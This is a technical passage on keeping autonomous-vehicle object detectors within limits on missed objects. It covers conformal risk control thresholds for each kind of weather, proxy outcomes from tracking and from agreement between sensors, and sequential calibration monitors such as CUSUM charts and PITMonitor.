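After the scores are corrected, the vehicle still needs a rule for which detections to keep. If the scores are calibrated, software can estimate how many of the boxes it keeps are false. For example, three boxes at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 contain 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.7 false alarms on average. It can't estimate the number of missed objects this way, because a missed object has no score. When Taylor ran YOLOv8x, a large detector, on driving images and kept every box that scored at least 0.001, between 11% and 18% of the objects still had no matching box.

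Setting a detection threshold that limits missed objects requires images in which people have labelled every object. Conformal risk control uses these images to choose a threshold that keeps the expected share of missed objects within a stated limit.

### The rule

The method comes from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*. It needs a loss for each image, which here is the share of the true objects that no box above the threshold matches. If an image contains five cars and the kept boxes match four of them, the loss is 0.2. The procedure has three steps:

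1. Run the detector on n labelled images that it did not train on, and keep even the faintest boxes.
2. For each possible threshold, compute the loss in every image and take the mean.
3. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × mean loss + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the budget. The highest such threshold lets through the fewest false alarms.

The term 1/(n + 1) accounts for the next image, whose loss is unknown, by assuming the worst case, that the detector misses every object. Rearranging the rule shows that the mean loss can be at most α − (1 − α)/n. For a budget of 20%, this limit takes the following values.

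| Labelled images | Largest mean loss allowed |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.198 |
| 50 | 0.184 |
| 10 | 0.120 |
| 4 | 0 |

With 500 images, the correction is so small that the threshold is close to the one an engineer would read off a curve. No threshold satisfies the rule when there are three images or fewer.

The rule guarantees an expected loss of at most α on a new image if that image is exchangeable with the labelled ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 images is equally probable. The new image is then equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is their average loss, which the rule keeps at or below α. The proof also requires that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. This is true of missed objects, because a lower threshold only adds boxes, but not of the share of false boxes, which can rise or fall.

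The thresholding rule does not require calibrated scores because it uses only their order. A temperature fitted for one condition therefore changes that condition's threshold but not which boxes pass it.

The proof assumes that the loss in every image is within the budget at the lowest threshold. Taylor's images almost certainly violate this assumption, because if the detector never finds one of the two cars in an image, that image has a loss of 0.5 even at the lowest threshold. The expected loss can then exceed the budget, by at most the average amount by which the mean loss at the lowest threshold exceeds α. This excess is negligible with many images and a budget well above the share of objects never detected, but not with 50 images and a budget just above that share.

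### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over possible new images and calibration sets, not for each image or each calibration set, as Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*. A detector could meet a 20% limit by finding every object in four images out of five and none in the fifth. The miss rate also varies with the calibration set. When Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to images of gut polyps, with a 10% limit and 1,000 calibration images, the miss rate over 1,000 random splits of the data averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. A team calibrates only once, so its miss rate could easily be near 11%.

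Averaging the miss rate over images also gives a different result from computing it over all objects. *Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (Hulsman, Comte and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a detector that finds 9 of 10 nodules in one lung scan and 1 of 2 in another. It misses 17% of all nodules, but its miss rate averaged over the two scans is 30%. Averaging over images gives a lone pedestrian on an empty street as much weight as a queue of cars in another image, which seems right for safety. But within an image, a distant parked car counts as much as a child at the kerb. A team that cares more about the child can compute the loss only on people within stopping distance, if it has enough labelled images that contain them.

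It also matters what counts as a found object. One of the losses that Andéol and colleagues use compares only the number of boxes with the number of objects, because a later step of their method enlarges the boxes to cover the objects. Under that loss alone, an image with five missed pedestrians and five false boxes would count as perfect. Taylor's loss requires a box to match the object's class and overlap it, and is the better choice for a vehicle that uses the boxes as they are.

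### A threshold for each kind of weather

Taylor applied the rule separately in each weather condition, without retraining YOLOv8x. The test images came from DAWN, which has real traffic scenes in fog, rain, snow and sand, and from BDD100K, the dashboard footage mentioned earlier. The budget was 20% for both.

| Images | Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, fog | One for all weather | 25.1% | Not given |
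| DAWN, each kind of weather | Separate | 18.8–19.4% | 1.6–6.2 |
| BDD100K, night | From clear days | 28–36% | Not given |
| BDD100K, night | Separate | Within the 20% budget | 43–117 |

The single threshold exceeded the limit on missed objects in fog in 98% of 200 random splits, so the result was not due to an unlucky split. With separate thresholds, the mean loss was close to what the formula predicts. DAWN has 187 to 256 cleanly labelled images for each kind of weather, and using half of them to set the threshold gives an allowed mean loss of 19.1% to 19.4%.

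The night results are much less encouraging. The 20% limit on missed objects is close to the share of objects that the detector never finds, so the threshold has to drop low enough to accept boxes with very low scores, most of which are false. On BDD100K's training images, the detector produced about 153 boxes per frame at the lowest score, so a threshold that gives 117 false alarms keeps a large part of its output.

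At 30 frames a second, 43 to 117 false alarms per image is about 1,300 to 3,500 every second. If an image contains ten objects and the detector finds eight, only 6% to 16% of its boxes mark real objects. A car that braked for every box would be braking almost constantly. The false alarm rates on DAWN are more manageable, but even 1.6 per image is about 48 a second.

A tracker can remove many false boxes by ignoring those that appear in only one frame. But the guarantee applies to the boxes that pass the threshold, so it doesn't cover objects the tracker then discards, such as a faint pedestrian. To limit how many objects fail to reach the planner, engineers should compute the loss on the tracker's output. They also need to check that lowering the threshold never makes the tracker lose an object, since the proof depends on this.

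The number of false alarms that results from limiting missed objects depends heavily on the task. Hulsman and colleagues found 91% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. Clinical systems usually produce 1 to 4 false alarms per scan, and a radiologist looks at each one. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, set a 5% limit on missed fire and smoke images, and only 1.2% to 3.0% of the images without fire or smoke raised an alarm. One high-confidence box in an image is enough to raise a fire alarm, but a car has to find every object.

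It seems best to treat the night-time false-alarm rate as a test result and not to deploy the threshold that produces it. The rate means this detector, with this camera, can't keep missed objects below 20% at night without raising more false alarms than a vehicle could tolerate. The remedy would be night-time training data, a second sensor, a lower speed or a smaller operational design domain.

### Pricing a missed object

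Taylor's alternative is the rule introduced earlier. The designer first chooses λ, the number of false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed object, and the system keeps a box if its calibrated probability p of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). For a box with a 12% chance of being real, the table compares the expected loss from keeping it (1 − p) with the expected loss from dropping it (λp).

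| λ | Cut-off | Cost of keeping | Cost of dropping | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.48 | Drop |
| 19 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 2.28 | Keep |

With λ = 19, the system keeps a box even if boxes like it are false 19 times out of 20. That might suit a delivery robot, for which slowing down does little harm. On a motorway, where needless braking can cause a collision, a designer may prefer a smaller value. Engineers also choose a λ, perhaps without realising it, when they set a threshold by maximising the F1 score, a common measure that balances false boxes against missed objects. On Taylor's data, that λ was about 1.8, which is low if the missed object might be a person.

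Fog can have opposite effects on the cost rule and conformal risk control. If fog makes boxes with a given raw score less likely to be real, the cost rule, which sets no limit on missed objects, drops some boxes that it would keep in clear air. Conformal risk control limits missed objects but not false alarms, so it may have to lower its threshold in the same fog because the detector is missing more objects.

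The cost rule also depends on good probabilities. Taylor estimates them with gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The model uses 68 numbers that describe each box and its surroundings, and needs no weather label. Its ECE on BDD100K was 0.11 percentage points, but dilution by the many faint boxes in each frame could explain much of that low value. Checking the boxes near the cut-off is more informative. With λ = 10 the cut-off is 9.1%, but in DAWN's fog 17% of the boxes near it were real. The rule therefore behaved in fog as if λ were about 5, and dropped boxes that the designer had meant to keep.

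Much of the evidence for this rule is still to come. Taylor reports results for separate thresholds and several comparisons between versions of the cost rule. In one comparison, using the detector's internal outputs for each box cut the total cost by 2.8% on BDD100K and 0.5% on DAWN, relative to a simpler model. Knowing the weather helped to keep within a limit on missed objects, but choosing a separate threshold for each kind of weather to minimise cost made almost no difference (0.98 to 1.03 times the cost of one threshold).

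The main comparison, between the extra boxes kept by the box-by-box rule and by a single threshold, is only planned, as are the correction for fog and the tests with smaller detectors. The plan also includes applying conformal risk control to λ itself. A larger λ keeps more boxes, so the share of missed objects never rises as λ grows, and the rule from the start of this section still applies. The vehicle would then use the larger of the designer's λ and the λ that the miss budget requires. This combination is sensible, but it would not reduce the number of extra boxes needed to meet the miss budget at night.

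### When the weather persists

Setting a separate threshold for each condition accounts for differences between conditions, but the images within a condition must still be exchangeable. A car driving through fog sees many images of the same fog, which may last all morning, rather than a random sample of foggy images. If half of the calibration images show light fog, with 10% of objects missed, and half show dense fog, with 30% missed, the average meets a 20% limit. The car would still miss 30% of objects throughout a morning of dense fog.

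For a fixed threshold, the expected share of missed objects can rise by at most the total variation distance between the calibration situation and the current one, which measures how much their probabilities differ on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0.1 could raise the share from 20% to 30%. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method by giving more weight to calibration images that resemble the current situation, such as recent ones. In their simulated series with two abrupt changes, the miss rate fell from 24.6% to 19.6% with a limit of 20%, according to Taylor's summary. However, the distance in their bound is usually unknown, so the bound can't be used to measure the actual increase in misses. Weighting also reduces the effective amount of data. If each step back in time reduces the weight by 1%, the total weight never exceeds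 that of 99 full images. A moving car would need fresh labels too, as with any method that adapts the threshold on the road.

A more practical response is to treat whole drives as the exchangeable units. *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024) does this for prediction sets, with guarantees that cover a new environment as a whole. To set thresholds the same way, each labelled drive gets a loss of 1 if the detector misses more than 20% of its objects and 0 otherwise, and the rule uses a budget of 10%. With 50 foggy drives, the threshold has to be low enough that the detector misses more than 20% of the objects in at most 4 of them. The chance that it misses more than 20% in a new foggy drive is then at most 10%, provided the new drive is exchangeable with the other 50 and the lowest threshold can bring every drive to 20% or less. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction*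 (2026) also covers cases where a little data from the new group is already available.

Few public datasets contain enough drives for this. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested thresholds that limit the share of wrong boxes from a lidar detector. Wrong boxes are the opposite error to missed objects, but the data problem is the same. In one split, a threshold chosen in clear weather for a 10% limit gave about 9% wrong boxes in clear weather and 17% in rain. When Patel and Jung treated every frame as independent, they could often show that the share of wrong boxes with such a threshold exceeded the limit in rain. When they counted whole recordings instead, they could not show whether it did, because each test had only 9 to 12 rainy recordings.

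They also calculate the minimum number of independent recordings needed to show, with 95% confidence, that an error rate is below a limit. It is about 3 divided by the limit, even if no errors occur. A limit of 1% would therefore take about 300 recordings in rain alone. Conformal risk control needs fewer because it guarantees the limit only on average.

### When the system misrecognises the condition

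Separate thresholds also depend on the system's ability to recognise the condition, and Taylor's attempts to estimate the weather from the camera image did not isolate fog. If the system applies the fog threshold in 70% of foggy images and the all-weather one in the rest, the expected share of missed objects is about

0.7 × 19.4% + 0.3 × 25.1% = 21.1%,

which is over the budget. The true figure could be higher if objects are also harder to find in the misclassified images.

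When the system is unsure which condition applies, the safe choice is the lowest threshold among those for the conditions that might apply. Lowering a threshold never adds missed objects, so the limit on missed objects holds whichever of those conditions is the true one. However, it produces more false alarms. A car that can't tell dusk from night would have to use the lower night-time threshold at dusk and accept the extra false alarms. If it picks the wrong threshold, the mistake may not be visible in its list of detected boxes.

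## Finding out on the road whether predictions were right

To notice that it is using the wrong correction or threshold, a system has to find out which of its detections were correct. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, notes that true labels are often unavailable once a system is in service. Engineers therefore rely on proxy outcomes, which stand in for the true outcome but can be wrong themselves. For example, if the radar also registers a pedestrian that the camera detected, the detection was probably correct. The main sources of proxy outcomes, listed below with rough delays, differ in how quickly they give an answer, which predictions they cover and how they go wrong.

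| Source | Delay | Predictions covered | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking in hindsight | Seconds | Objects that the vehicle later sees up close | A persistent false detection looks confirmed |
| Agreement between sensors | Under a second | Objects in range of both sensors | The second sensor misses a real object, or both make the same mistake |
| Map of fixed objects | Under a second | Signs, poles, kerbs | The map is out of date |
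| Driver intervention | Seconds | A few mistakes that affected the driving | The driver had another reason |
| Later labelling | Hours to weeks | Any recording that the fleet uploads | The labeller misses the object too |
| Result of a robot's action | Seconds to minutes | Predictions that the robot acted on | The action fails for another reason |

### Hindsight from tracking

A car driving at 15 metres per second towards a parked van 90 metres away is 30 metres from it four seconds later. The van then returns about nine times as many laser points and is much easier to recognise. Because the tracker has linked the near detection to the far one, software can go back and mark the far one as right or wrong. *Label and Sample* (2018) used near detections to correct far ones of the same vehicle.

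Software that works on a complete recording can also use what happened after a doubtful moment. *MotionSync* first runs an ordinary tracker, then makes a second pass that smooths each path and fills the gaps where an object was briefly hidden. On a standard test, the full system reduced missed cars from 1,252 to 578 and broken tracks from 438 to 61, compared with the published tracker it extends. The second pass leaves a gap open if filling it would require an impossible acceleration. Without this rule, it filled more gaps but confused one car with another more often. For a monitor, a wrongly filled gap is worse than an open one, because the monitor would check predictions against an object that wasn't there.

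Later observations can also confirm a mistake, because a bush that looks like a pedestrian at 90 metres may still look like one at 30. *MotionSync* checks for such "ghost tracks" with a separate network that labels individual laser points, and deletes or relabels a track if too few of the points inside its boxes match its class. A track with no laser points inside it is kept without being checked. Ghost tracks can be common in automatic labels. Human reviewers deleted 164 from one indoor scene of *IndoorCrowd* (2026).

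Checking predictions about hidden objects needs more caution. Papais, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *BeyondSight* that about 30% of the road users in a widely used driving dataset return no laser or radar points at any given moment. They reconstructed the hidden parts of each path from the positions before and after. To measure the error, they removed some visible parts, reconstructed those too, and compared the results with the true positions. Their evaluation allows a looser match the longer an object has been out of sight. A monitor could use the same tolerance, but smoothing can't recover a sudden turn made behind a lorry.

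### Detections that never get an outcome

Later observations mostly confirm objects that were easy to see and stayed near the vehicle's path. This selection can look like a change in calibration. Suppose a detector produces 1,000 distant detections with a score of 0.60, of which 600 are real. In clear weather, the tracker follows 80% of the real ones until the vehicle is close enough to confirm them. It refutes half of the false ones, while the other half disappear after a few frames without being confirmed or refuted. In fog, the tracker loses more of the real objects and confirms only half.

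| | Real | False | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All detections | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| With an outcome, clear weather | 480 | 200 | 71% |
| With an outcome, fog | 300 | 200 | 60% |

The detector is perfectly calibrated at this score in both conditions, but a monitor that counts only known outcomes would record a fall of 11 points. It would also make the detector look underconfident in clear weather.

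The monitor should therefore count unresolved detections separately. In clear weather there are 320, so the true share correct could be anywhere from 48% to 80%. A labelled sample can narrow this range. If 80% of real detections and 50% of false ones in the sample are resolved, dividing the counts of resolved real and false detections by these rates gives 600 and 400 again. Estimating the rates for fog requires a separate sample.

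Missed objects are harder to count because, as *TRIM* (2026) points out, they may leave no candidate detection. Following an object's track back through earlier frames reveals some of them. If the detector first finds a pedestrian at 40 metres, but she had been in plain view since 90 metres, the frames in between count as misses. *Failing to Learn* (2017) also compared the two images from a stereo camera to look for objects that the detector had found in only one. Both methods need at least one successful detection, so neither can reveal an object that the detector never finds.

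A gap in a track is a miss only if the object was visible. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026), which studies vehicles that share their detections, counts a missing report only where the location is declared visible. It also ignores new evidence about objects far from every vehicle. This reduces false alarms, but it leaves out the distant objects that are most likely to be missed.

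### Agreement between sensors

A second sensor can check the first almost at once. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) treats each comparison as a test that passes or fails. If the camera's list of obstacles doesn't match the lidar's, the test fails without showing which sensor is wrong, but more tests can help. Suppose the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the radar, while those two agree. One version of the method looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the results, which here is a fault in the camera. The paper also adds tests over time, such as checking that an obstacle doesn't vanish while it is still in view, and these improved the results slightly. In simulated driving, the methods typically ran in under five milliseconds.

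*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests a similar way to judge which sensor is wrong when there are only two and they disagree. A small model predicts the current scene from earlier ones and the vehicle's motion, and the sensor whose output differs more from the prediction is more likely to be wrong.

A comparison also needs a result for missing data, separate from agreement and disagreement. *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (2024) describes a monitor, tested on a model car, that shows a green flag if the camera and lidar lists match, a red one if they don't, and a black one if data is missing. If missing data counted as disagreement, a loose cable would be recorded as a detector error.

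Matching objects between sensors introduces its own errors. In *Radar-Camera Fused Multi-Object Tracking* (2025), the radar often failed to separate objects that were close together. Fusing the radar with a camera reduced the miss rate to about 0.3%, but imperfect matching between the two sensors contributed to a false positive rate of over 4%. So a pedestrian in a group may go unconfirmed, and the software may match her radar return to a false box beside her.

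A finer check uses the whole predicted box. *Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) takes a predicted vehicle's position, size and heading, simulates the radar points it should produce, and measures their distance from the observed points. This could reveal a box with the wrong heading, which a test for a nearby radar return would accept.

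The second sensor in any of these comparisons must not have helped produce the detection. If a fused detector uses lidar, agreement with the lidar is weak evidence that the detection was right.

### When the second sensor gets worse

Let p be the true share of correct detections, a the share of real objects that the second sensor confirms, and f the share of false detections that it confirms by mistake. The sensors then agree on a share

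A = a·p + f·(1 − p).

Solving for p gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

p = (A − f) / (a − f).

Suppose 80% of detections are real objects (p = 0.80), and the second sensor confirms 90% of real objects and 10% of false ones. The sensors then agree on 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 74% of detections, and the correction recovers p as (0.74 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.80.

Now fog weakens the second sensor, so that it confirms only 70% of real objects, while the detector stays perfectly calibrated. For detections with a score of 0.80, agreement falls to 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 58%. The old correction gives (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.60, so the monitor would wrongly show the detector as overconfident by 20 points. With the correct value, a = 0.7, the same agreement gives (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.60 = 0.80.

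*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses this formula for a different kind of checker, a language model that grades answers, and identifies the same weakness, which is that reusing the correction assumes the checker's error rates haven't changed. That assumption fails for sensors because their error rates change with the weather.

With the clear-weather figures, an error of one percentage point in a shifts the result by about one point, while the same error in f shifts it by a quarter of a point. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical tests, where the result depends mainly on how many true cases the test finds when most people have the disease. Most high-scoring detections are real, so engineers should measure the second sensor's misses most carefully.

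### When two sensors fail together

Shared mistakes have the opposite effect and can hide a loss of calibration. Suppose spray behind lorries lowers the actual share of correct detections from 0.80 to 0.60. The second sensor still confirms 90% of correct detections, but the spray makes it confirm half of the false ones instead of a tenth. The sensors then agree on 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 74% of detections, the same as before, so the corrected estimate stays at 0.80 and the monitor raises no alarm.

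Antonante and colleagues acknowledge that a comparison can pass when both sensors miss the same obstacle. But one of their probability models doesn't reflect this, because it treats each fault as having an independent chance of making the test fail. If each fault alone has a 90% chance of doing so, two together have a 99% chance. That is reasonable for unrelated faults, but when two detectors overlook the same pedestrian, their lists of obstacles match, so the second fault makes the test less likely to fail.

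Networks trained separately can still make mistakes on the same inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained image classifiers with different data, designs and starting values. Even the most diverse networks made errors that had a correlation close to 0.60. If two such networks are each wrong on 10% of images, both are wrong on 6.4%, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The experiments used small images, including handwritten characters, so this correlation may not apply to a camera and a lidar. Simulating views from different sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to gain the full benefit of independence.

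*From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) recommends judging redundancy by the failures it covers instead of the number of sensors, so it matters which conditions disable each sensor. A second camera behind the same dirty windscreen adds little. In spray, radar is a better check on the camera than lidar is.

### Maps, other vehicles and drivers

A map can reveal an object that no sensor detected. If the map places a sign in clear view and the detector reports nothing, the detector missed the sign. Before counting a miss, the system should use lidar to check that nothing blocks the line of sight, and it has to allow for some error in position. *WayPOP* (2026) measured how well laser points on signs and parked vehicles lined up between consecutive frames after correcting for the vehicle's motion. The surfaces were still misaligned by about 7 to 10 centimetres, and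 errors in the map and in the vehicle's own position add to that.

Roadworks can make a map wrong overnight, and maps give no direct information about pedestrians or traffic. Signs also reflect headlights straight back, so a detector may find every sign at night and still miss a person in a dark coat. Fixed objects are still useful for checking the second sensor. If the lidar usually registers 90% of mapped poles at 50 metres and now registers 70%, the agreement correction needs a new value of a.

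For moving objects, a vehicle with a known position can serve as the reference. *Lessons Learned from the Real-World Deployment of Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) used a test vehicle with satellite positioning to check the tracks from sensors at a road work zone. The vehicle's clock has to match the sensors' clocks closely, because a car at 20 metres per second moves a metre in 50 milliseconds.

Driver interventions are much less informative. If a car makes 20 detections a second at 50 kilometres per hour and its driver intervenes once every 1,000 kilometres, there is one intervention for about 1.4 million detections. The driver may also have braked because the car planned badly or because the driver is cautious, and drivers may take over sooner in heavy rain even if the detector works as well as ever. A lack of interventions doesn't confirm the detections either, since a falsely detected pedestrian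 on the pavement may never affect the driving. Antonante and colleagues similarly argue that fewer interventions suggest a vehicle has improved but are not evidence that it is safe. Interventions are most useful for choosing which recordings to examine.

### The results of a robot's actions

A robot can test some predictions by acting on them. If a gripper closes on a cup and its force sensor registers a steady load, the cup was probably where the detector placed it. If a wheeled robot crosses a patch of gravel without its wheels slipping, the gravel was passable.

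But whether a grasp succeeds also depends on the rest of the robot. Suppose the detector places 90% of objects correctly, and the gripper holds 90% of those and none of the others. Then 81% of grasps succeed. If the gripper's rubber pads wear down and it holds only 80% of the correctly placed objects, the success rate falls to 72%, and the detector seems to have got worse. Testing the gripper regularly on an object in a known position would separate the two causes.

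Acting on predictions also creates a strong selection effect. A robot that attempts only grasps with a score above 0.7 gets no data on whether its lower scores are right. Where a failed grasp does little harm, the robot can attempt a random 5% of the grasps that score between 0.3 and 0.7 and count each result 20 times. But a robot that drives onto a slope it rated as unsafe may not come back, so calibration at those scores has to come from labelled data or from cautious probing at the edge of such terrain.

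### Labelling recordings later

People can label any object in a recording, including those the detector missed, but this takes time. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that labelling an image takes at least 5 minutes, and up to 90 minutes if every pixel is labelled. The earlier estimate for one score bin in one condition was 1,180 detections from 60 drives. If each image contains one such detection, labelling the images at 5 minutes each takes about 98 hours, or roughly €900 at Germany's 2019 minimum wage.

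Human labels contain errors too. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) report 18% missing and inaccurate labels in the original ground truth they rechecked. If 80% of a detector's predictions are correct but labellers overlook 10% of the real objects it finds, only 72% of its predictions will appear correct.

Automatic labelling is cheaper and can use whole recordings. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Offboard 3D Object Detection from Point Cloud Sequences*, combined laser scans from many moments and reported labels as good as human ones. A detector trained on *MotionSync*'s labels and a quarter of the human ones reached 96.9% of the accuracy it had with all the human labels. This shows that the labels are good for training, which is an easier test than judging individual detections. *Distant Vehicle Detection Using Radar and Vision* (2019)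 also trains on automatic labels, which miss some vehicles, but doesn't treat them as the truth.

Labels from the vehicle's own sensors also get worse with distance. *UniLiPs* (2026) evaluates automatic boxes on motorways out to 250 metres, with a matching threshold of 6 metres. This evaluation can show whether a distant lorry exists, but not which lane it is in. Labelling from a different viewpoint helps more. *When the City Teaches the Car* (2026) uses roadside sensors to label objects far from the car or hidden from it, and *Drones as Annotators* (2026) adds a view from above. These methods work only where someone has installed the sensors or flown the drone, so they suit test routes better than ordinary roads.

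### Auditing a proxy

To measure a proxy's two error rates, engineers need a random sample of detections from each condition. People label every detection in the sample, including those for which the proxy gave no answer, and engineers count how often the proxy confirmed real detections and how often it confirmed false ones. In *Self-Supervised Person Detection in 2D Range Data using a Calibrated Camera* (2020), labels derived from a camera were right for 91.6% of the people and 99.4% of the background in a laser scan. But the method couldn't label anyone within a metre of the sensor, where a mistake by a moving robot would matter most. An audit should therefore report gaps in coverage as well as error rates.

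If engineers label 300 independent detections in clear weather and find 240 real and 60 false, the earlier confirmation rates have 95% margins of error of about 4 percentage points for a and 8 for f. The corrected share of 0.80 then has a margin of about 4 points, even with unlimited unlabelled detections. The 300 labels alone, without a second sensor, give a margin of 4.5 points, so the correction barely improves precision at the time of the audit. It is useful later, but the error rates may have changed by then.

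Fresh labels are more useful when combined with the proxy. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes an estimator that starts from the share correct in the labelled sample and adjusts it for how unusual the sample was:

p = share correct in sample + λ × (agreement overall − agreement in sample),

where engineers choose λ to make the margin of error as small as possible. Suppose 82% of a foggy sample is correct and the sensors agree on 62% of it, but on only 58% of all foggy detections. The best λ in this example is about 0.39, so the estimate is 0.82 − 0.39 × 0.04 = 0.80. With 300 labels, the margin falls from 4.5 points to about 3 in clear weather and 4 in fog. The gain is smaller in fog because the second sensor is a poorer guide there.

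If nobody has labelled any foggy detections, the engineers can only guess how well the second sensor works in fog. If it could confirm anywhere from 70% to 90% of real objects, an agreement of 58% means that between 60% and 80% of the detections are correct. The monitor should report that whole range, since the detector could be overconfident by anything from 0 to 20 points.

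## Raising an alarm from a stream of outcomes

Once outcomes or proxy outcomes arrive, the monitor has to detect when there are too many mistakes to be explained by chance. Repeating an ordinary statistical test produces too many false alarms. Suppose an engineer tests each day's outcomes at the 5% level, so that a perfectly calibrated model fails on 5% of days. The engineer will see about 18 false alarms a year on average, and the chance of a year with none is 0.95³⁶⁵, which is less than one in a hundred million.

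Testing all the data so far, instead of each day's data, slows the accumulation of false alarms but doesn't stop it. *Who Drifted* (2026), a paper on automatic graders of language-model answers, reports that a common rolling test raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams from one dataset and 67% from another, while a method designed for continuous checking did so on 3%. Dividing the 5% by 365 would also limit false alarms, but only for one year.

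A monitor can limit false alarms by guaranteeing a long average wait before one occurs, known as the average run length, or by capping the probability of ever raising one. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) point out in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that a monitor with a finite average run length is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. At two outcomes a second, an average run of 10,000 outcomes lasts only 83 minutes. Capping the probability is stricter but often lengthens the alarm delay, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

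### The calibration CUSUM chart

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart for industrial quality control in 1954. It adds up small pieces of evidence that a process has changed and raises an alarm when the sum crosses a limit. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) adapts the chart to confidence scores.

The engineer first decides which loss of calibration the chart should catch. Franck and colleagues describe it with two numbers, δ and γ, which turn a stated score s into the assumed true probability:

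g(s) = δs^γ / (δs^γ + (1 − s)^γ).

This is Platt scaling in another notation, with γ = 1/T and ln δ = b. Each outcome then contributes

W = ln[g(s)/s] if the prediction was correct, and W = ln[(1 − g(s))/(1 − s)] if it was wrong,

and the chart keeps the running sum

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + W_t).

Suppose a detector's boxes with a score of 0.8 should be right 80% of the time, and the engineer wants to detect a fall to 60%. A correct box adds ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.29 to the sum, and a wrong one adds ln(0.4/0.2) = +0.69. While the detector is calibrated, the sum loses 0.09 per outcome on average and keeps returning to zero. If the share of correct boxes falls to 60%, the sum gains about 0.105 per outcome on average. Without the floor at zero, a long good period would build up a large negative sum that later mistakes would first have to cancel.

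Software sets the limit by simulation. At every step, it draws at least 5,000 sets of outcomes, assuming the current scores are calibrated, and computes the sum that each set would produce. It sets the limit at the value that only a share α of the simulated sums exceed, then discards the sums above the limit before the next step. The chance of a false alarm at each step is therefore about α, and the average run length is about 1/α. The limit also adjusts to the scores, which is useful because a mistake is much more surprising at some scores than at others.

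Franck and colleagues ran simulations with α = 0.005, which should give an average of 200 steps before a false alarm. With calibrated predictions, the average was 205 to 234 steps. When they doubled or halved the odds or the log-odds behind the outcomes, the alarm came after an average of 28 to 43 steps with one outcome per step, and 14 to 31 with several. These delays are somewhat optimistic, because each chart was set to detect exactly the change that occurred.

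A more realistic test used a network that sorts small photographs into vehicles and animals. Franck and colleagues trained and recalibrated it without any birds or aeroplanes. They monitored it on 3,500 images of the familiar kinds, followed by 4,000 images, half of which showed birds or aeroplanes. With α = 0.00001, the chart raised no alarm during the familiar images and raised one at image 3,533, 33 images into the second set.

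Four charts were each designed to detect a different change. The chart for vehicles becoming more common than the scores implied and the chart for scores that were too extreme both detected this one, but the charts for the opposite changes missed it. An engineer who doesn't know how calibration will fail should therefore run several charts together. The experiment was easier than driving, because every image had an immediate, correct label and half of the late images belonged to new kinds. Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay if unfamiliar objects appear only occasionally.

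### PITMonitor

Farran's PITMonitor, published in March 2026, caps the probability of ever raising a false alarm. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), a number between 0 and 1 that shows where the true value fell in the predicted distribution. For a detection with a score of 0.8, software can draw a random number between 0 and 0.2 if the box is wrong, and between 0.2 and 1 if it is right. If the scores are calibrated, these numbers are spread evenly, so 20% fall below 0.2. If only 60% of the boxes scored 0.8 are right, 40% fall below 0.2.

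Each new outcome then goes through four steps:

1. Rank the new PIT value among all the values so far. If R_t is its rank among t values and V_t a random number between 0 and 1, compute p_t = (R_t − 1 + V_t)/t. If the 100th value is the third smallest, p_t lies between 0.02 and 0.03. As long as the values keep coming from one distribution, whatever its shape, p_t is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.
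2. Convert p_t into a payoff. The monitor divides the range from 0 to 1 into B equal bins and counts how many earlier values of p fell in each, starting every count at 1. The payoff e_t is B times the share of the counts in the new value's bin. With 10 bins, a bin that holds 20% of the counts pays 2, and one that holds 5% pays 0.5.
3. Update the evidence with M_t = e_t(M_{t−1} + w_t), where M₀ = 0 and w_t = 1/(t(t+1)).
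4. Raise an alarm if M_t reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 5%.

M_t can be read as the money of a gambler who bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, every bin is equally likely, so the average payoff is 1 and the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with 1 unit and makes only such fair bets has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α, however often anyone checks. Statisticians call such a running measure of evidence an e-process.

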